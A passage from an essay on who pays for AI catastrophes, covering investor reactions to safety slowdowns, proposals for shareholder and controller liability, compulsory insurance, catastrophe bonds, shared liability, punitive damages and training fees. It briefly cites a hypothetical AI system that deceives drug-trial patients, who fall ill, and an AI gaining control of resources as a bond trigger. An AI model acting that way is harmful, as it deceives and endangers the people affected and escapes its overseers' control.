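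OpenAI has no listed shares, so no market price shows how its investors reacted to the cancellation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that small investors on the website Stocktwits were "bearish" about the company, but few of them were posting. Six weeks later, OpenAI raised $15 billion at a much higher valuation than in March. The cancellation evidently did not deter those investors, though some may have paid less because of it.

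The clearest market reaction came two weeks before the cancellation. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk agreed with him. AI shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday 14 September. Nvidia lost 3 percent and Intel 6 percent, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel" (2026).

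Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 11 percent that day. In April they had fallen by as much as 11 percent after a report that OpenAI had missed its targets for sales and new users, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump On Report of Startup Missing Targets*. SoftBank's shareholders seem to have disliked a slowdown for safety about as much as disappointing sales. But Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which would have disappointed them on its own.

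Not every technology company lost value. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose as investors considered which companies might profit by spending less on data centres. Meta had been down more than 1.4 percent in early trading. The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also rose, perhaps because slower progress would give them more time before AI agents replaced their products, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*.

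If investors had thought the slowdown would prevent a serious risk of catastrophe, shares in companies far from AI should have risen. Instead, S&P 500 futures fell by about 0.7 percent before the stock market opened. This is only weak evidence that investors dismissed the risk, because much of the economy had come to depend on AI spending, and hearing the industry's leaders describe the danger may have made some investors more worried. Others doubted there would be a slowdown at all. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, pointed out that companies could keep selling their current models while they paused work on new ones.

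### A promise that competition ended

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its valuation kept rising that year, but its revenue was growing so fast that it is impossible to tell whether the new policy affected the valuation.

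Neither the trust nor Anthropic's public purpose prevented the change. Both can protect the company from shareholders who want faster growth, but not from a rival that releases a better model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

Anthropic's suppliers add to the pressure. After September's sell-off, Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, asked who would pay for the industry's data centres if the race slowed, since the leases and debts would remain, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Anthropic has to pay about $70 billion by September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Suppliers can press for payment without the vote that shareholders would have to win to make Anthropic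 change course.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to develop AI at a safe pace and said the company's stronger finances would make it more determined to do so, according to Hindustan Times. The money does make a pause more affordable, because roughly $250 billion would cover the company's payments for a few years even if sales stopped growing.

Anthropic's shares rose that day. Investors may have admired the pledge, or they may not have expected it to cost them anything. The second explanation fits the prospectus better, since Mowshowitz found nothing in it that commits Anthropic to slowing down unilaterally.

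### Free to be careful, free to be reckless

An investor in an ordinary listed company who thought a pause was too expensive could campaign to replace the directors. Such a campaign would fail at Anthropic, so the founders can give up a year's profits without losing their jobs. This protection is valuable if diversified investors want a company to take every promising gamble, as venture capital funds often do.

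But the same votes would also defeat a pension fund that wanted Anthropic to slow down. In the earlier example of faster deployment, a founder with 2 percent of the AI company would gain $2 billion, while an investor who owned the whole market could expect to lose money if most of the damage fell on other listed companies. Based on their shareholdings alone, the founders have more reason to take the risk than almost any other investor.

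Giving founders control makes people safer only if the founders care about more than their shares and judge the danger well. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI safely, and they have pledged most of their wealth to charity. But founders who believe they are more careful than their rivals can convince themselves that they must stay ahead, and public shareholders could not stop them.

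Meta is an example of the cost of ignoring outside shareholders. For years it resisted investors who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about harm to children, and the shareholders who had asked for more caution must bear their part of the cost.

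## What could make investors bear more of the risk?

None of the ownership rules at OpenAI or Anthropic requires investors to pay more than they put in. Some proposals from lawyers and economists would make shareholders, or the people who control the company, pay any damages the company can't. Others would make insurers, bond investors or rival developers pay them, or would charge the company before any disaster happens.

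### Sending shareholders the bill

In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when a company can't pay its accident victims in full, its shareholders should cover the shortfall in proportion to the shares they hold. Lenders would still have no claim on shareholders. California had a similar rule for all company debts until about 1930.

Suppose a rich investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company, two hoteliers with almost no other money own the rest, and a fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Victims could collect the whole $200 million from the rich investor under the rule that applies to partnerships, but under the proportional rule they could collect only $10 million from her and very little from the hoteliers. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that victims would recover less because the proportional rule resolves Easterbrook and Fischel's main worries. People could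 still spread their savings over many companies, and nobody would need to check how rich the other shareholders were.

The rule would change the decision to fund the $10 billion venture from the earlier example. If the venture succeeds, the company is worth $300 billion but has a 10 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. If the owners had to pay for all of that harm, the company would be worth minus $200 billion to them. With the $3 billion safety measure, which halves the risk, it would be worth $47 billion, so they would buy the measure. But the venture has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding, so its expected value at the start would be $4.7 billion, and they would not have invested $10 billion in it.

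This assumes that the owners could pay. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophe was unlikely to cost more than about five times what a listed company was worth. A saver with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in such a company might then owe $25,000, which would be painful but which they could pay. In the example, the shortfall is almost 16 times the company's value, so the same saver would owe about $78,000. The rest of the portfolio would probably have lost value too.

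### Who pays when shares change hands?

Shares change hands, so the law would have to choose a date and hold whoever owned shares on that date liable. If it chose the date of the court's judgment, owners who expected to be liable could sell, or even give, their shares to people with no money. If it chose the date of the harm, a court in a case like asbestos would have to trace everyone who had held shares over ten or twenty years.

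Hansmann and Kraakman suggest a compromise that would make shareholders liable if they held shares on the earliest of three dates: when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that such claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor. Managers could announce the date, and a court would set one if they didn't. Anyone who bought shares afterwards would owe nothing for that accident, so trading could continue. The earlier holders could buy insurance against the eventual judgment.

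A court might have decided that DuPont's executives already expected claims in 1991, when they put off their health study. It might then have charged any shortfall to that year's shareholders instead of those who held the shares when the company settled in 2017. But an investor who sells AI shares in 2027 would owe nothing for a danger that nobody recognises until 2035. The buyers would take on that risk, and if they understood it, they would deduct all of the expected harm from the price. Under limited liability, well-informed buyers in the earlier example deducted only 6 percent of the expected harm.

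Bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of customers of failed companies, so collecting from thousands of shareholders could be feasible too. Hansmann and Kraakman would charge the cost of collection to any shareholder who contested the bill and lost. They also doubt that the risk would deter people from buying shares, since every driver already faces unlimited liability for accidents.

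### Would the shares move out of reach?

The law professor Joseph Grundfest accepted the case for the rule for the sake of argument but objected that it would be hard to enforce. In *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992), he predicted that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors from whom victims couldn't collect. Investors with money to lose would hold safer shares, and both groups could use other financial contracts to get much the same mix of risk and return as before.

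Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, identified several ways in Grundfest's argument that investors could avoid liability, and proposed a response to each. A company might raise most of its money through convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and leave the few shares with people who couldn't pay. They would let courts treat those bonds as shares. A bank might set up a fund that held only one dangerous company's shares and sold investors a claim on the profits. Courts could disregard the fund and hold its investors liable. Small shareholders might owe too little to be worth suing, but a federal law could put all the claims before one court and make people who refused to pay cover the legal costs.

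Foreign investors are the hardest problem, because their courts may refuse to enforce an American judgment. For dangerous industries, Hansmann and Kraakman would require perhaps 60 percent of shareholders to be American residents, institutions with large American assets, or investors from countries that had agreed by treaty to let American courts judge such cases. A company could avoid the requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. They concede that these rules would have costs and that the whole scheme might not be worth it.

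Their answer is fairly convincing for companies with rich, visible shareholders. An American court could collect from Anthropic shareholders such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Collecting from the founders would be harder. If Anthropic did $1 trillion of harm and had $250 billion to pay for it, a founder with 2 percent of the shares would owe $15 billion, but the shares that make up most of that founder's wealth would by then be nearly worthless. The proportional rule would therefore have the least effect on founders, even though they hold the most votes.

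### Making the controllers pay

In *Against Limited Liability*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki (2026) proposes a federal law that would make whoever controls a company personally liable for the harm it wrongfully causes. Ordinary shareholders would keep their protection, so they could still diversify. He calls limited liability, as it applies to accident victims, "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes", and lists AI among the technologies that could make it more destructive.

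According to LoPucki's summary of the article, the person in control when the company acted wrongly would pay, even if the harm appeared after they had sold their stake. Victims could usually collect in one lawsuit instead of thousands. To address Grundfest's point about foreign investors, LoPucki would make controllers everywhere accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States. Anyone who left a judgment unpaid would lose access to the American market, which few AI developers could do without.

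LoPucki supports his case with an estimate that businesses shifted $4.3 trillion of costs onto others in 2017. The figure appears to be Ralph Estes' total adjusted for inflation, which includes price-fixing and many other costs, so it is weak evidence about catastrophes.

The proposal would work well against a rich parent company that hides a dangerous business in a subsidiary. It is harder to apply to the AI companies. Anthropic's founders share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and if the trustees counted as controllers, few sensible people would accept the job. OpenAI's controller is a charitable foundation whose main asset is OpenAI shares. Even a founder with $20 billion could pay only 2 percent of $1 trillion in damages.

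Fear of personal ruin could still make a founder more careful. But the venture funds, pension funds and technology companies that supply most of the money would face the same capped loss as today, so the proposal would affect how AI companies behave more than whether investors fund them.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurance premium makes owners pay for risk every year, while the company still has money. Shavell showed why a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do will often buy too little insurance, so the law would have to require it. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommended such a requirement for frontier model developers. These developers alone would be liable for catastrophes their models caused, even if they hadn't been careless, but only up to a legal limit.

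Insurance can also make companies less careful, and Trout later collected examples of insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. He therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers only the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the few large developers would jointly own one specialised insurer, called a mutual. It would have no competitors to undercut, and each member would have a reason to want the others inspected. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, since it would be insuring itself.

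The nuclear industry has such a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes as critical to its effective self-regulation. But reactor owners had decades of operating records to learn from, while AI developers release new models every few months.

The amount of cover also limits how much premiums can encourage safety. Suppose the company in the earlier example had to buy $20 billion of cover before it knew whether it would succeed. With a 1 percent chance of the accident, a fair premium would be $200 million. The $3 billion safety measure would halve that chance and save the company $100 million in premiums. This would raise the measure's value to the owners from $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion, which is still less than it costs, so they wouldn't buy it. The insurer would have much more influence if the company needed cover to operate and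 the insurer could refuse it until the company adopted the measure.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass part of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. A separate company holds the investors' money in safe assets. Investors earn high interest, but if a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money pays for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue similar bonds, and that developers with better independent safety ratings pay less interest.

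The proposal assumes that investors in the bonds would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year to AI disasters. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want an extra four to six times that amount, so the developers would pay 10 to 14 percent a year in total. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within a few years, but even $5 billion would cover only 2.5 percent of the damage from a hurricane like Katrina.

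The bonds would also be hard to sell. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes don't usually cause stock market crashes. An AI disaster probably would cause one, at least among technology shares, so bondholders would lose money when their other investments were likely to be falling too. AI Frontiers suggests that they could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Investors would also know much less about the models than the developers do, an obstacle that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* stresses.

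Somebody must also decide when a disaster has happened. A court ruling would be accurate but slow. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the payment might not match the actual damage. The bonds could instead pay out when losses across the whole industry passed a certain level, but then a careful developer would share the cost of a careless developer's accident.

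The price of such a bond would give the public a useful estimate of the chance of a disaster, made by investors risking their own money. It would give little information about the disaster's size, because bondholders, like the lenders in Simkovic's argument, can lose only what they put in. A disaster that used up the bond's $500 million and one that did $5 trillion of harm would cost them the same.

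### Making rivals share the cost

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other developers should pay the rest. American nuclear reactor owners must similarly contribute after an accident at another owner's plant. Each AI developer would then have a reason to monitor its rivals, and developers might share safety tools. They now have little reason to develop such tools because competitors can easily copy them. Friedman suggests exempting developers' safety agreements from competition law.

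A developer might become more reckless if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman therefore proposes that rivals pay nothing until the responsible company has used up everything it owns. Its owners would then have as much to lose as they do now, and the extra caution would have to come from pressure by rivals. He would consider exceptions for a company whose survival made everyone safer, for example because it was close to a breakthrough in safety research. Any company would want such an exception, and owners who expected to get one would be less afraid of a disaster.

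He would divide the bill among developers according to how risky each one is, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, model size and revenue. Those numbers measure a developer's size more than its care. The American government's old fee for nuclear plants had the same defect. Large developers would also have a new reason to keep start-ups out of the industry, since a company with $2 billion could leave them with a $1 trillion bill.

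Together, the developers could pay much more than any one of them could alone. They could raise about $2 trillion if Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX contributed half their profits for 15 years at recent levels, Anthropic contributed its $250 billion, and OpenAI contributed all the money investors gave or promised it in 2026. That would cover the extreme blackout, but only about an eighth of the cost of the pandemic. However, an accident that led governments to restrict every AI company would destroy many of the profits needed to pay for it.

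### Charging for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if it didn't happen. When a smaller accident reveals a risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for, courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss.

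He gives an example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A developer's AI system has trouble recruiting patients for a risky drug trial, so it deceives some of them, and they fall ill. A more capable system with the same fault might have done far more harm. Each victim's punitive award would be

N × (victim's harm ÷ expected payable harm) × (E ÷ average E)

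where N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect, and payable harm is harm for which the company could actually compensate people. E measures how closely this kind of accident is linked to the catastrophe. It is high if the precautions that prevent the accident would also prevent the catastrophe.

Suppose the patients suffer $10 million of harm, and releasing the system also carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm for which damages could never be collected. N is then $1 billion. If the expected payable harm was $10 million, and every injury is equally linked to the larger danger, the patients receive $10 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. A patient who suffered a tenth of the harm gets $100 million of the punitive damages. A precaution that halved the chance of the catastrophe would reduce the award by $500 million, so a developer that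 expected to face such a suit would be willing to spend $400 million on it.

This calculation assumes that the release was certain to injure somebody. If the chance were only 1 in 10, the expected payable harm would be $1 million, and the formula would give an award of $10 billion. The award has to be that large because nine times out of ten the release would injure nobody and the developer would pay nothing. A start-up with $2 billion couldn't pay it, so the company's assets would again limit what it pays.

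The award also depends on a probability that nobody can observe. Weil would ask organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, to estimate how likely a system was to be able to cause each kind of disaster, and how likely it was to do so if it could. A jury would then hear from experts and choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached before the release. If the experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the award could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion.

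Trout doubts that this would work. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Developers could also hide or prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this last risk in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says that it makes E especially important. With E included, a developer would save little by preventing an accident that had little connection with the catastrophe.

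The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would test Weil's method, because a jury would have to decide how likely the same failure had been to cause something far worse. But some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first, and Weil says in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method can't deal with those.

### A fee for each training run

In the paper that criticises Weil, Trout proposes an alternative that doesn't depend on an accident happening. Developers would pay the government a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. The fee would be based on the harm the model might do, so a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm would incur a fee of $1 billion. The government could use the money to support safety research, giving the most extra money to projects that many developers had chosen to fund.

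The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. In theory, people who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answer when setting the developer's fee. Most of the experts surveyed would have to be independent.

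This would probably produce steadier estimates than a series of juries. But the method rewards people for saying what they believe, and honest experts can all be wrong. Danial Lashkari's warning about the wording of survey questions would also apply.

### When no payment is large enough

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, about five times what all the large developers together could pay under the generous assumptions above. Shareholders could add more, but a disaster on that scale would also destroy much of their wealth. Trout notes that governments couldn't pay after extinction either.

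A payment made in advance can still discourage a developer from taking the risk, even if nobody would survive to use the money. But as the risk rises, the charge soon exceeds what any company could pay. At $10 million per person, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A 1 in 1 million chance of extinction, the figure in one of Weil's examples, would justify a charge of $80 billion, which Anthropic could pay. A 1 percent chance would justify a charge of $800 trillion, which would amount to a ban.

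Regulators can impose a ban or a safety rule directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that lawsuits work better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than the government does, and that lawsuits save effort because courts act only after harm has occurred. He argued that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for all the harm or might never be sued. A regulator can make a company spend $3 billion on a precaution whether the company has $10 billion or $300 billion to lose. Because each approach has different weaknesses, Shavell favoured using both for many dangerous activities.

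A catastrophe caused by AI has both of the features that favour regulation. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that lawsuits do little to stop overconfident companies. If each developer releases a model when it thinks the danger is small enough, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to release first. A rule that applies to everyone doesn't depend on each developer's judgment. In a theoretical model by Chen and colleagues, regulation can reduce extreme risks more effectively than liability, although making companies pay more than the actual harm can help with ordinary accidents.

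Shavell's condition about knowledge, by contrast, favors liability over regulation, because developers understand their models better than any regulator does. Rules can also become outdated quickly. Friedman gives the example of compulsory safety audits for models above a certain size, which would miss dangerous smaller models once developers learned to build them. Companies can also lobby a single agency more easily than hundreds of courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues about which tool should come first. By 2026 he was also calling for compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

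Strict rules of either kind might push developers to move abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. LoPucki's idea of threatening to close the American market could also be used to enforce safety rules.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. As enacted, the law doesn't require developers to buy insurance, prove they could pay for a disaster or hire an outside auditor, though they must say how they use outside evaluators. The published plans could help victims in court, since judges often treat a breach of a safety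 law as strong evidence of carelessness.
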